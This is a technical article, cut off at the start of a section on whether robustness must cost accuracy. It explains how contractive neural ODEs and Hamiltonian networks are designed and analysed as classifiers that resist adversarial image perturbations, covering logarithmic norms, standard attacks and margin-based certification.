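# Contractive neural ODEs and Hamiltonian networks as robust classifiers

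## Neural ODEs, classifiers and small input changes

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a neural network whose hidden state changes continuously over time instead of layer by layer. The state is a vector x(t) that follows the equation dx/dt = f(x, t), where f is a small network with trained weights. The input determines the state at time 0, and the state then evolves until a fixed time T. The flow map is the function that takes the state at time 0 to the state at time T.

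A neural ODE can form the middle part of an image classifier. Several research groups have proposed choosing f, the function that defines the ODE, so that the classifier resists noise and deliberate tampering by design. Many of them look for contractive dynamics, in which the distance between any two trajectories shrinks exponentially. A slightly altered image gives a slightly altered starting point, and the difference should then fade as the equation runs. It is harder to establish whether it fades in a way that protects the predicted label.

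### The three-part classifier

The usual design has three stages. For an input image u, and in close to the form that Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, give it, they are:

- input layer: x(0) = φ(u)
- neural ODE: dx/dt = f(x, t), for t from 0 to T
- output layer: scores = W x(T) + b

The input layer φ turns pixels into a state vector. In Zakwan and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, φ is a convolutional layer. The output layer is linear and gives one score per class, and the highest-scoring class is the prediction. A softmax function usually then converts the scores into probabilities, but it keeps their order, so the prediction stays the same.

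Contraction is a property of only the middle stage, the flow map. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and the constant for a chain of functions is at most the product of their separate constants. If the flow map shrinks every distance to a fifth, while the input layer can stretch distances fivefold and the output layer threefold, the bound for the whole classifier is 5 × 1/5 × 3 = 3, because the contraction only cancels the input layer's stretching.

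### An Euler step is a residual layer

For most choices of f nobody can write down the solution of the equation, so a computer approximates it. The simplest way is the forward Euler method. Split the interval from 0 to T into N steps of length h = T/N, and at each step move the state a short way in the direction that f gives:

x_{k+1} = x_k + h f(x_k, t_k)

Without the factor h, this is also the formula for one layer of an ordinary residual network (ResNet), a standard architecture for image recognition in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it.

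Researchers used the correspondence between ResNets and differential equations in both directions. In *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, Haber and Ruthotto (2019, first version 2017) added a step size h to the ResNet formula and examined whether small changes in the input grow as they pass through the network, as a numerical analyst would for a differential equation. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) took the limit of ever smaller steps and ever more layers, which gives a differential equation, and used a general-purpose solver to solve it. Their paper popularized the name "neural ODE". On MNIST, their continuous network had a test error of 0.42%, against 0.41% for a comparable ResNet, so the change barely affected accuracy on that easy dataset.

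An adaptive solver adjusts where and how often it evaluates f to keep the numerical error within a tolerance set by the user. Many of the robustness papers instead fix the Euler steps in advance. Zakwan and colleagues used h = 0.1 with 4, 8 or 12 layers, so their equations ran to T = 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2. They trained and tested an ordinary deep network. Calling it a neural ODE means interpreting the weights of layer k as a description of f at time t_k, and h as the length of time that the layer covers.

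The interpretation is useful only if the network behaves like its equation, which depends on the step size h. Take the one-dimensional equation dx/dt = −ax with a positive. The gap between two exact solutions shrinks in proportion to e^(−at), while an Euler step multiplies the gap by 1 − ha. With ha = 0.5, the gap halves at each layer. With ha = 3, the factor is −2, so the gap doubles at each layer even though the equation is contractive. Haber and Ruthotto give the general stability condition for the forward Euler method as |1 + hλ| ≤ 1 for every eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f.

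Chen and colleagues point out that a neural ODE has a unique solution if the network f has finite weights and uses activation functions such as tanh or ReLU, and that uniqueness makes the flow map invertible. Two different starting states of the exact equation therefore never merge, so a contractive neural ODE shrinks a perturbation but cannot remove it in finite time.

### Noise, worst cases and how to measure them

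Perturbations can be random or adversarial. Random noise is generated without reference to the classifier. Zakwan and colleagues, for instance, tested their networks with Gaussian noise of variance 0.05 and 0.2, and with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a chosen share of the pixels black or white. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make a particular classifier fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use the standard definition, in which the perturbed image is valid, lies within distance ε of an image that the classifier labels correctly, and gets its highest score for a different class.

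Which input changes count as small depends on how distance is measured. The two most common measures are l2 and l-infinity. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define both on pixel values from 0 to 1. The l2 size of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change.

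The l2 size of a change to an image with n pixel values is at least its l-infinity size and at most √n times as large, a maximum it reaches when every pixel value changes by the full amount. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and √784 = 28, so an l-infinity change of 0.03 can have an l2 size of up to 28 × 0.03 = 0.84. CIFAR-10 photographs have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so n is 3,072 and the factor is about 55. A common l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, about 0.031, which allows an l2 size of up to about 1.74.

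Contraction results are easy to misread because most use Euclidean distance, while many attacks use l-infinity. On MNIST, a guarantee for every l2 perturbation up to 0.03 covers all l-infinity perturbations only up to 0.03/28, or about 0.001, which is less than one grey level in an 8-bit image (about 0.004).

An attack also changes a classifier's output far more than random noise of similar size does. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average magnitude m. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε and matches the sign of each change to the sign of the weight, the changes add up and the score moves by εmn. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel. When the weights all have the same magnitude, the score then typically moves by εm√n, which is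 28 times smaller for MNIST's 784 pixels.

So it should be possible to add a lot of noise and do less harm than an attack does, and tests show this. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and nothing clips the result, Gaussian noise of variance 0.05 on an MNIST image has an l2 size of about 6.3, more than seven times the 0.84 of the attack above. People can still read such digits easily. Training on noise also does little against attacks. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained normally got 89.4% of their adversarial MNIST images wrong. Training with random changes of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% for one type of noise and 90.4% for another, while training a network of the same kind on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%. Good accuracy under noise is therefore useful but poor evidence of robustness to attacks.

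### The attacks

Five attacks recur in the literature on neural ODEs, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the image u and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, giving u + ε sign(∇L). This single step needs little compute. For a linear two-class model, it finds the change of up to ε per pixel that raises the loss most, but when the loss surface curves, it can fall far short of the largest possible increase.

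Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size, each time moving the image back to the nearest point within the allowed distance. It usually starts from a random point within that distance. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses hardly varied. They took this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but did not claim to have ruled out rare, worse perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

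The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack searches for the smallest input change that causes a misclassification, rather than the most damaging change within a size limit. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times the gap between the highest class score and the score of a chosen wrong class, and it chooses the constant by binary search.

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) needs no gradients from the network. It shifts the image slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compares the two outputs, and averages many such comparisons to estimate the gradient. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) turned this older optimisation method into an attack for networks whose gradients are missing or useless.

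AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, is a suite of four attacks with no parameters for the user to tune. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which only queries the network's outputs. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They call it a minimal test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. It became the common benchmark, and the public leaderboard RobustBench used it to score more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

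### Empirical and certified accuracy

Empirical robust accuracy is the fraction of test images that the network still labels correctly under any one of these attacks. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find adversarial images that the first one missed. Even if every attack tried on an image fails, an adversarial version of it may still exist.

That bound can be very loose. Uesato and colleagues re-tested published defences in 2018. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 steps out of 255, the defence PixelDefend had an accuracy of 75% under the original type of evaluation and less than 10% under theirs. The accuracy of a denoising defence for the much larger ImageNet dataset fell from 75% to 0%. Gradient masking causes some such overestimates. Adversarial images still exist, but the gradients lead the attack in the wrong direction. The defence that held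 up was adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images throughout its training. Its accuracy was 47% under the original type of evaluation and stayed close to that under theirs.

Certified accuracy, a lower bound on true robust accuracy, is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a proof rules out a change of label under every perturbation up to a stated size. One way to get such a proof is to compare the margin, which is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, with the most that the perturbation can change the scores. For the same network, norm and size, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified and empirical figures. The gap between those two figures may come from weak attacks, a loose proof, or both. Proofs have tended to be loose, and in 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not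 yet compete with the empirical robustness of adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 when the perturbations were large.

A contractive neural ODE has some appeal here because contraction holds for every pair of trajectories, regardless of which attacks someone has tested.

### The central hypothesis

For a classifier built around a neural ODE, the image supplies the initial condition. If the influence of the initial condition fades over time, the influence of a perturbation to the image should fade with it. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, express the aim as an inequality between any two solutions x₁ and x₂:

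‖x₁(T) − x₂(T)‖ ≤ C ‖x₁(0) − x₂(0)‖

A large C means that the equation may amplify small changes. With C = 1 the flow map is non-expansive, meaning it never increases distances, and with C below 1 it shrinks every distance. The logarithmic norm bounds the momentary growth rate of distances and can be used to compute C. Even when distances decay exponentially, a sizeable part of a perturbation can remain, because the equation is often solved over a short time. For example, if distances shrink at rate 1 until T = 1.2, about 30% of the perturbation remains.

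The concern goes back to Haber and Ruthotto, who warned that a network with unstable dynamics can amplify small deviations into wrong labels and mentioned adversarial attacks as an example. Chen and colleagues list low memory use, computation that adapts to the input, generative modelling and irregular time series as the benefits of their method, but do not mention robustness among them.

Haber and Ruthotto also recognised a drawback of contraction. They sent three points in the plane through ten identical residual layers with h = 0.1 and tried three weight matrices. With positive eigenvalues, two points that began close together moved apart in opposite directions. An antisymmetric matrix rotated the points around the origin and roughly preserved their distances. With negative eigenvalues, all the points moved towards the origin. This is the behaviour the hypothesis calls for, but Haber and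 Ruthotto counted it as a failure because, over a long enough run, it erases the differences between inputs that the classifier needs to tell classes apart. De Marinis and colleagues do not require contraction, for the same reason. They aim for a moderate C above 1, arguing that requiring C below 1 can significantly reduce accuracy on clean images.

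## How contraction is defined and checked

A bound on the distance at time T leaves open what happens on the way there. Contraction theory works with a bound that holds at every moment. The dynamics dx/dt = f(x, t) are contractive if there are constants C and ρ > 0 such that any two solutions satisfy

‖x₁(t) − x₂(t)‖ ≤ C e^(−ρt) ‖x₁(0) − x₂(0)‖ for all t ≥ 0

The number ρ is the contraction rate. Zakwan and colleagues used this definition in 2022. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2025), from the same group, sets C to 1 and notes in a footnote that the more common definition leaves C free.

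The constant C in the contraction inequality matters a great deal for a classifier. Setting t = 0 shows that C is at least 1, and any larger value allows distances to grow before they shrink. If C = 3 and ρ = 1, the bound on a perturbation's relative size, Ce^(−ρt), stays above 1 until t = ln 3, or about 1.1. A network that stops at time T = 0.4 could therefore double a perturbation and still satisfy the definition. An engineer who only wants to know where a system settles can ignore C, because the exponential decay eventually outweighs any constant, but a neural ODE often stops well before that happens.

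### From the Jacobian to the flow map

Nobody can check every pair of trajectories, so in practice one looks for a condition on f. For Euclidean distance the derivation is short. Write z = x₁ − x₂ for the gap between two solutions and differentiate its squared length:

d/dt ‖z‖² = 2 zᵀ (f(x₁, t) − f(x₂, t))

The difference between the two values of f equals Mz, where M is the average of the Jacobian J along the straight line from x₂ to x₁. The right-hand side is therefore 2 zᵀMz.

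M is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2. The antisymmetric part pushes the gap z at right angles to itself, which turns z without changing its length, so it contributes nothing to zᵀMz. The symmetric part contributes at most its largest eigenvalue times ‖z‖². That eigenvalue is the logarithmic norm of M, written μ(M).

Suppose μ(J) ≤ c at every state and every time. Averaging symmetric matrices cannot push the largest eigenvalue above the largest one among them, so μ(M) ≤ c as well, and

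d/dt ‖z‖² ≤ 2c ‖z‖²

Integrating from 0 to T and taking the square root gives

‖x₁(T) − x₂(T)‖ ≤ e^(cT) ‖x₁(0) − x₂(0)‖

The flow map therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most e^(cT). If c is negative, the dynamics are contractive with C = 1 and ρ = −c. If c is zero, they are non-expansive. If c is positive, the bound allows distances between states to grow. If c is also the smallest valid constant, some pairs of nearby states move apart for a while, although they may come back together by time T.

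Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability*, prove that an upper bound of c on the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian is equivalent to a one-sided Lipschitz condition. For Euclidean distance, this condition is (x − y)ᵀ(f(x) − f(y)) ≤ c ‖x − y‖² for all x and y. It contains no derivatives, which helps with ReLU networks, whose Jacobian does not exist at the kinks.

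When the weights change from layer to layer, c can change too, and the exponent becomes the integral of c(t) over the run. If distances grow at a rate of at most 2 for the first 0.4 units of time and then shrink at a rate of at least 3 for another 0.8, the exponent is 0.8 − 2.4 = −1.6, and at most about 20% of the perturbation remains. So a flow map can shrink every distance even if the dynamics expand some of them for part of the run.

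A more familiar bound, e^(‖J‖T), uses the ordinary matrix norm ‖J‖, the largest factor by which J stretches any vector. This bound is never below 1, so it cannot prove contraction. For example, the equation dx/dt = Ax, where A has rows (0, −10) and (10, 0), rotates the plane and preserves all distances. The norm of A is 10, so at T = 1 this bound allows distances to grow by a factor of about 22,000. The logarithmic norm of A is 0, which gives a bound of exactly 1. For linear equations, *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (2022) shows that μ(A) is the smallest constant c for which e^(ct) bounds the growth in distance at every t ≥ 0.

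Published versions of the test differ by a factor of two. In the 2025 paper, Zakwan and colleagues require the matrix −ρI − (J + Jᵀ) to be positive definite and call the result contraction at rate ρ. But J + Jᵀ is twice the symmetric part of J, so the condition only ensures μ(J) < −ρ/2, which guarantees a rate of ρ/2. The dynamics are still contractive, but with ρ = 1 and T = 1.2, up to 55% of a perturbation may remain, compared with 30% at the stated rate.

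Germund Dahlquist introduced the logarithmic norm in his 1958 thesis to bound the errors of numerical solutions, as Söderlind (2006) recounts in *The logarithmic norm. History and modern theory*. Lozinskii also introduced it that year, without reference to neural applications. A rounding error and an altered pixel both displace the state, and in both cases the question is how much the equation magnifies the displacement. Davydov and colleagues credit Lohmiller and Slotine with introducing contraction theory under that name in 1998. Bullo's textbook *Contraction Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2026) covers the modern theory.

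### Why eigenvalues are not enough

The usual stability test for a linear equation dx/dt = Ax is whether all the eigenvalues of A have negative real parts. If they do, every solution tends to zero, but perturbations can still grow substantially before they decay, so passing this test does not guarantee that a classifier is robust.

Let A have rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1). Both eigenvalues are −1. The symmetric part has rows (−1, 5) and (5, −1), with eigenvalues 4 and −6, so the logarithmic norm is 4. Writing p and q for the two components of a perturbation, the exact solution is

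p(t) = e^(−t) (p(0) + 10t q(0)), q(t) = e^(−t) q(0)

A perturbation of length 1 that lies entirely in q becomes (3.68, 0.37) by t = 1, a length of about 3.7. The second component decays, but while it does, it adds to the first with a weight of 10. The worst growth over all starting directions peaks just before t = 1, also at about 3.7, and it takes until t ≈ 3.6 for every perturbation to shrink below its initial length. The run lengths in Zakwan and colleagues' 2022 experiments, at most 1.2, would all fall in the period of amplification.

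The logarithmic norm correctly shows that a perturbation can grow, but it overestimates how much. Its bound at t = 1 is e⁴, or about 55. A perturbation grows at rate 4 only while it points along (1, 1), and the dynamics immediately turn it towards a direction of slower growth. It would reach the bound only if it pointed along (1, 1) the whole time.

The origin in this example is Lyapunov stable, meaning that trajectories that start close enough to it stay close, and asymptotically stable, because they also converge to it. Neither property limits the distance at a finite T. A trajectory must start within about 0.027 of the origin to be sure of staying within 0.1 of it, and Lyapunov stability requires only that some such starting distance exists, however small. Changing the 10 in the matrix to 1,000 leaves both eigenvalues at −1, so the origin still meets both definitions, but the worst growth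 at t = 1 rises to about 368.

In their 2025 paper, Zakwan and colleagues object to an earlier neural ODE design based on asymptotic stability. They point out that trajectories that eventually converge can be arbitrarily far apart after a finite time, so asymptotic stability may be the wrong property for robustness.

A second problem is that nonlinear equations can have several stable equilibria. The equation dx/dt = x − x³ has two, at 1 and −1. Trajectories that start at 0.01 and −0.01, only 0.02 apart, end up near opposite equilibria, almost 2 apart. Distances grow near the boundary at x = 0, because the Jacobian there is 1.

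Contraction rules this out because it covers every pair of starting points. But it can also cause the loss of class differences that Haber and Ruthotto warned of, since contractive dynamics with fixed weights have exactly one equilibrium, to which all trajectories converge. Zakwan and colleagues answered in 2025 that T is finite and the designer can tune ρ, so training need not bring the trajectories together at one point. That seems right, but it also means that the guarantee and the ability to tell classes apart both depend on stopping early.

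The 2 by 2 example is contractive if C can be chosen freely, since the definition holds with ρ = 0.5 and C of about 7.4, but it is not contractive in Euclidean distance if C is fixed at 1. A reader therefore needs to know C and the norm to infer much about a neural ODE's robustness from the statement that it "is contractive".

### Activation functions and the worst-case slope

For a linear equation the Jacobian is the same everywhere, and one eigenvalue computation settles the matter. A neural ODE has an activation function, so its Jacobian depends on the state and therefore on the image. Consider the simple form

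dx/dt = σ(Ax + b)

where σ acts on each component separately. By the chain rule the Jacobian is DA. Here D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the slope of σ at the i-th component of Ax + b. If the slopes always lie between m and 1, the bound c has to cover every matrix D with entries in that range:

c = max over D of μ(DA)

Checking A alone is not enough. If A has rows (−1, 4) and (−4, −1), its symmetric part is −I, so μ(A) = −1, which alone would suggest contraction. Suppose σ is a leaky ReLU with slope 1 for positive inputs and 0.1 for negative ones. At a state where the first unit's input is positive and the second's is negative, DA has rows (−1, 4) and (−0.4, −0.1), and its logarithmic norm is about 1.3. The different slopes prevent the 4 and the −4 from cancelling in the symmetric part, which turns part of the rotation into stretching.

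Neither ReLU nor tanh can make this form of network contractive over the whole state space, whatever A is. Where every ReLU unit is off, f is zero, so states do not move and the distance between them never shrinks. The slope of tanh is always positive but gets arbitrarily close to zero. De Marinis and colleagues therefore require m > 0, which they obtain by slightly modifying the activation function. Zakwan and colleagues make a similar assumption for networks of this form in 2025. The contractive Hamiltonian networks avoid the problem by adding a linear term to the dynamics.

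The worst D is the one that maximises the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part. This eigenvalue is a convex function of the slopes, so its maximum lies at a corner of the permitted range, where every slope is either m or 1. Two units give only four corners to check, but 784 units give 2⁷⁸⁴, roughly 10²³⁶, so De Marinis and colleagues treat the search as an optimisation problem instead of listing them all.

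If f has several layers of its own, the Jacobian is a product of such matrices, and the exact worst case is even harder to find. In *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues describe a way to verify contraction by bounding the Jacobian over a whole set of states. The method uses interval analysis, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. Passing the test proves contraction over that set, but contractive dynamics may fail it if the intervals are loose. Evaluating the logarithmic norm at many sampled states takes much less computation and can expose a violation, but it cannot rule out violations between the samples.

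### Weighted norms, and where C comes from

Contraction can also be checked in a weighted norm, which measures the length of a vector x as ‖Rx‖ for some invertible matrix R. The same derivation applies with RJR⁻¹ in place of J. If μ(RJR⁻¹) ≤ −ρ everywhere, the weighted distance shrinks from the start at a rate of at least ρ, with no constant factor in front of the exponential.

An attacker's budget is in ordinary pixel distances, however, so the bound has to come back to the ordinary norm. Converting the initial distance to the weighted norm costs a factor of at most ‖R‖, and converting the final distance back costs at most ‖R⁻¹‖:

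‖x₁(t) − x₂(t)‖ ≤ ‖R‖ ‖R⁻¹‖ e^(−ρt) ‖x₁(0) − x₂(0)‖

So C = ‖R‖ ‖R⁻¹‖, the condition number of R. If R only rescales the components, C is the largest weight divided by the smallest, so equal weights give C = 1.

In the matrix A with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), perturbations can grow because the second component feeds into the first. A weighted norm with R = diag(1, 10) gives the second component ten times the weight. RAR⁻¹ then has rows (−1, 1) and (0, −1) and a logarithmic norm of −0.5, so the dynamics are contractive in the new norm. The perturbation (0, 1) has a weighted length of 10 at the start and 5.2 at t = 1, while its ordinary length rises from 1 to 3.7. Because the second component already has a large weight at the start, its transfer to the first doesn't increase the weighted length.

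| Time T | Worst actual growth | Unweighted bound, e^(4T) | Weighted bound, 10 e^(−T/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 25 | 6.7 |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 122 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 485 million | 0.82 |

The weighted bound is worse than the unweighted one at T = 0.4 but far better by T = 1.2. At T = 5 it proves that perturbations have shrunk, which the unweighted bound cannot do at any T. A weighting of this kind always exists for linear equations whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts, but C may be enormous.

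### The l1 and l-infinity norms

Contraction also makes sense for distances that are not Euclidean in any weighting. The general definition of the logarithmic norm works for all of them:

μ(A) = limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to 0 from above

For a linear f with matrix A, one Euler layer is a residual layer that multiplies its input by I + hA. The logarithmic norm of A is therefore the rate at which the layer starts to stretch or shrink distances as its step size h increases from zero.

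The squared-distance derivation no longer applies, because the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries) and the l-infinity norm are not differentiable everywhere. Davydov and colleagues use one-sided derivatives instead and arrive at the same kind of exponential bound. For these two norms the logarithmic norm needs no eigenvalues, only sums:

- l-infinity: μ(A) = the largest value, over rows i, of a_ii + Σ |a_ij|, summing over j ≠ i
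- l1: μ(A) = the largest value, over columns j, of a_jj + Σ |a_ij|, summing over i ≠ j

The diagonal entry keeps its sign, and it must be negative enough to outweigh the other entries in its row or column. For the matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), both formulas give 9. Weights help here too. *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2021) uses the norm max |x_i|/η_i with positive weights η_i, which multiplies each off-diagonal term |a_ij| by η_j/η_i. With η = (20, 1), the first row gives −1 + 10/20 = −0.5 and the second gives −1, so the dynamics contract at rate 0.5. The constant for ordinary l-infinity distance is C = 20.

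For dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), the l-infinity norm has a large practical advantage because it reduces the 2⁷⁸⁴ cases to 784 row sums. Multiplying A by D multiplies each row by its own slope, so the row's sum keeps its sign whatever the slope is. If every row sum of A is at most −r, with r positive, and no slope is below m, then μ(DA) ≤ −mr for every admissible D. However, the condition is demanding. The rotating matrix with rows (−1, 4) and (−4, −1) fails it because the l-infinity test uses the absolute values of off-diagonal entries, so 4 and −4 don't cancel.

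The choice of norm also matters for l-infinity attacks. Suppose a flow map on a state of 784 components shrinks every Euclidean distance to 0.3 of its initial value. A change of ε in every component has a Euclidean length of 28ε. The flow map reduces this length to at most 8.4ε, but the guarantee allows nearly all of the remaining change to be in one component. This Euclidean contraction can therefore increase l-infinity distances by a factor of up to 8.4. Jafarpour and colleagues motivate their work partly by noting that a network with a small Euclidean Lipschitz constant can still be very sensitive to tiny changes spread across the whole input.

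Jafarpour and colleagues study implicit networks rather than neural ODEs of the kind described so far. An implicit network computes its state x by solving the fixed-point equation x = F(x, u), where u is the input. This fixed point is also an equilibrium of dx/dt = −x + F(x, u), which is contractive if the logarithmic norm of F's Jacobian with respect to x stays below some c < 1. They prove that the fixed points for two inputs u and v are then at most L/(1 − c) times ‖u − v‖ apart, where L is the Lipschitz constant of F in u. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that penalising the input-output Lipschitz bound during training improved robustness to some classes of adversarial perturbation.

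Contraction plays a different role when the image enters the equation itself and keeps acting on the state. The dynamics can then run until the state no longer depends on its starting point but still depends on the image. A neural ODE classifier receives the image only as its starting point, so it cannot run that long without losing the image.

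## From low sensitivity to an unchanged prediction

A contractive flow map limits how far apart two end states can be, but a prediction depends on the order of the class scores. In their 2022 paper, Zakwan and colleagues infer robustness directly from low sensitivity. They argue that the network is robust because the sensitivity of x(T) to x(0) is below 1, so a small change at the input causes no significant change at the output. However, the "output" here is the end state x(T), which another layer still has to turn into scores. Even a tiny change in the scores can also flip the label if two classes nearly tie.

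### The margin certificate

A sound version of the argument uses the Lipschitz constant L of the whole classifier, from pixels to scores, and compares it with the margin M, the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. Both refer to the scores before any softmax. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that an l2 perturbation δ cannot change a correct label if

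‖δ‖ < M / (√2 L)

For the proof, let F(u) be the vector of scores, y the correct class and i any other class. The lead F_y(u) − F_i(u) is the inner product of F(u) with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2. The perturbation moves F(u) by at most L‖δ‖, so it changes the lead by at most √2 L‖δ‖. The lead was at least M before the perturbation, so it stays positive if √2 L‖δ‖ < M.

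Suppose a network with L = 3 gives an MNIST image scores of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.3 for its three leading classes, and the top score belongs to the correct class. The margin is 1.5, so the certified radius is 1.5/(1.414 × 3), or about 0.35. This radius covers l-infinity changes of up to 0.35/28, or about 0.013 per pixel, which is about three grey levels out of 255. An l-infinity change of 0.03 can have an l2 size of up to 0.84. Covering all such changes would require a margin of about 3.6 at the same L, or an L of about 1.26 at the same margin.

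Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a tighter version for networks that end in a linear layer. Let w_i be the row of weights for class i and L′ the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer. The lead over class i changes by at most L′ ‖w_y − w_i‖ ‖δ‖. If L′ = 1 in the example and the difference between the top two classes' rows has length 2, no perturbation smaller than 1.5/2 = 0.75 can swap those classes. This radius is twice the earlier one because the general formula allows for the largest difference between the two rows that the layer's norm permits.

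The certificate works in one direction only. A perturbation larger than the radius may change the label or may not.

### A contraction that protects nothing

Under the equation dx/dt = −ρx, the end state is x(T) = e^(−ρT) x(0). Now multiply the weights of the output layer by e^(ρT):

scores = e^(ρT) W x(T) + b = W x(0) + b

The ODE no longer appears in the formula, so this classifier has the same scores, decision boundary and adversarial examples as one without an ODE. With ρ = 10 and T = 1.2, the flow map shrinks every perturbation to about 1/163,000 of its size, but the classifier is just as fragile as it would be without the ODE.

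Keeping W fixed doesn't help either. If b = 0, the scores, M and L all shrink by the same factor, so the scores keep their order and the certified radius M/(√2 L) doesn't change.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the same predictions, accuracy and robustness. So although a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the entire classifier is a stronger property than a contractive middle, we still can't judge robustness from it without knowing the margins.

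Ordinary training encourages this kind of rescaling, because larger output weights are an easy way to increase the margins of correctly labelled images and so lower the usual cross-entropy loss. A contractive middle stage does not prevent this, but Tsuzuku and colleagues' training method does. It adds √2 cL to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius they want to certify. The correct class's original score must then exceed every other by more than √2 cL, and larger output weights raise that threshold along with the margin.

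### Which directions shrink

An uneven contraction can change the boundary. Suppose the state has two components, p and q, and two classes are centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Only p carries information about the class, but the output layer is imperfect and computes the first class's lead over the second as p + 3q. The flow map multiplies p and q by fixed factors over a run of length 1.

| Flow map | Factor for p | Factor for q | Lead of the first class | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary |
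|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | p + 3q | 0.32 |
| Shrinks both equally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1p + 0.3q | 0.32 |
| Shrinks mainly q | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9p + 0.3q | 0.95 |
| Shrinks mainly p | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1p + 2.7q | 0.04 |

Shrinking the irrelevant component q almost triples the distance to the boundary, bringing it close to 1. This is half the distance between the centres, and the farthest a single boundary can be from both. Shrinking p instead makes the classifier far more fragile than it is with no ODE. Yet the two uneven flows have the same contraction guarantee, C = 1 and ρ ≈ 0.105, because the slowest-shrinking component keeps 90% of its size in both.

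Each flow is an invertible linear map, so if training can adjust the output layer, it can produce any of these boundaries with any of these flows. Contraction affects which boundary training is likely to find, but not which are available.

Zakwan and colleagues trained an ordinary neural ODE and a contractive Hamiltonian one on six points in the plane, three per class, each with a linear output layer. They then measured how far every training point could move in any direction without being misclassified. This safe radius was 0.21 for the ordinary network and 0.7 for the contractive one. Because the radius is a distance in input space, rescaling the scores cannot increase it, so the contractive network was more robust on these points. But the gain came from the position of the decision boundary, which the ordinary network had put close to some of the training points. Six points are too few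 to show that contraction usually leads to a better boundary.

### The layers on either side

The certificate needs L for the whole classifier, and the usual bound is the product of the constants of the three stages. De Marinis, Murari and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, write this out for linear layers with matrices A₁ and A₂ around the equation dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), run until T = 1:

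L ≤ ‖A₁‖ ‖A₂‖ e^δ

δ is the worst-case logarithmic norm, max μ(DA), from the previous section. With ‖A₁‖ = 3 and ‖A₂‖ = 1, the bound on the whole classifier falls below 1 only if δ is below −ln 3, or about −1.1. If the norms of A₁ and A₂ are unlimited, no value of δ guarantees a bound below 1, so De Marinis and colleagues fix both norms. Their normally trained MNIST classifier had a δ of about 4.65, which allows the flow map to stretch distances by a factor of up to about 105.

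The product can greatly overstate L, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. For a network trained without regularisation, Tsuzuku and colleagues calculated a product bound about 40 times the largest gradient they could find, which is a lower bound on L. Two smaller sources of slack contributed factors of 1.13 and 1.82. Multiplied together, the three factors made the certified radius roughly 80 times smaller than the adversarial perturbations that an attack found. When an ordinary network fails certification, the reason may therefore be more that the bound is loose than that the classifier is fragile.

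### Must robustness cost accuracy?

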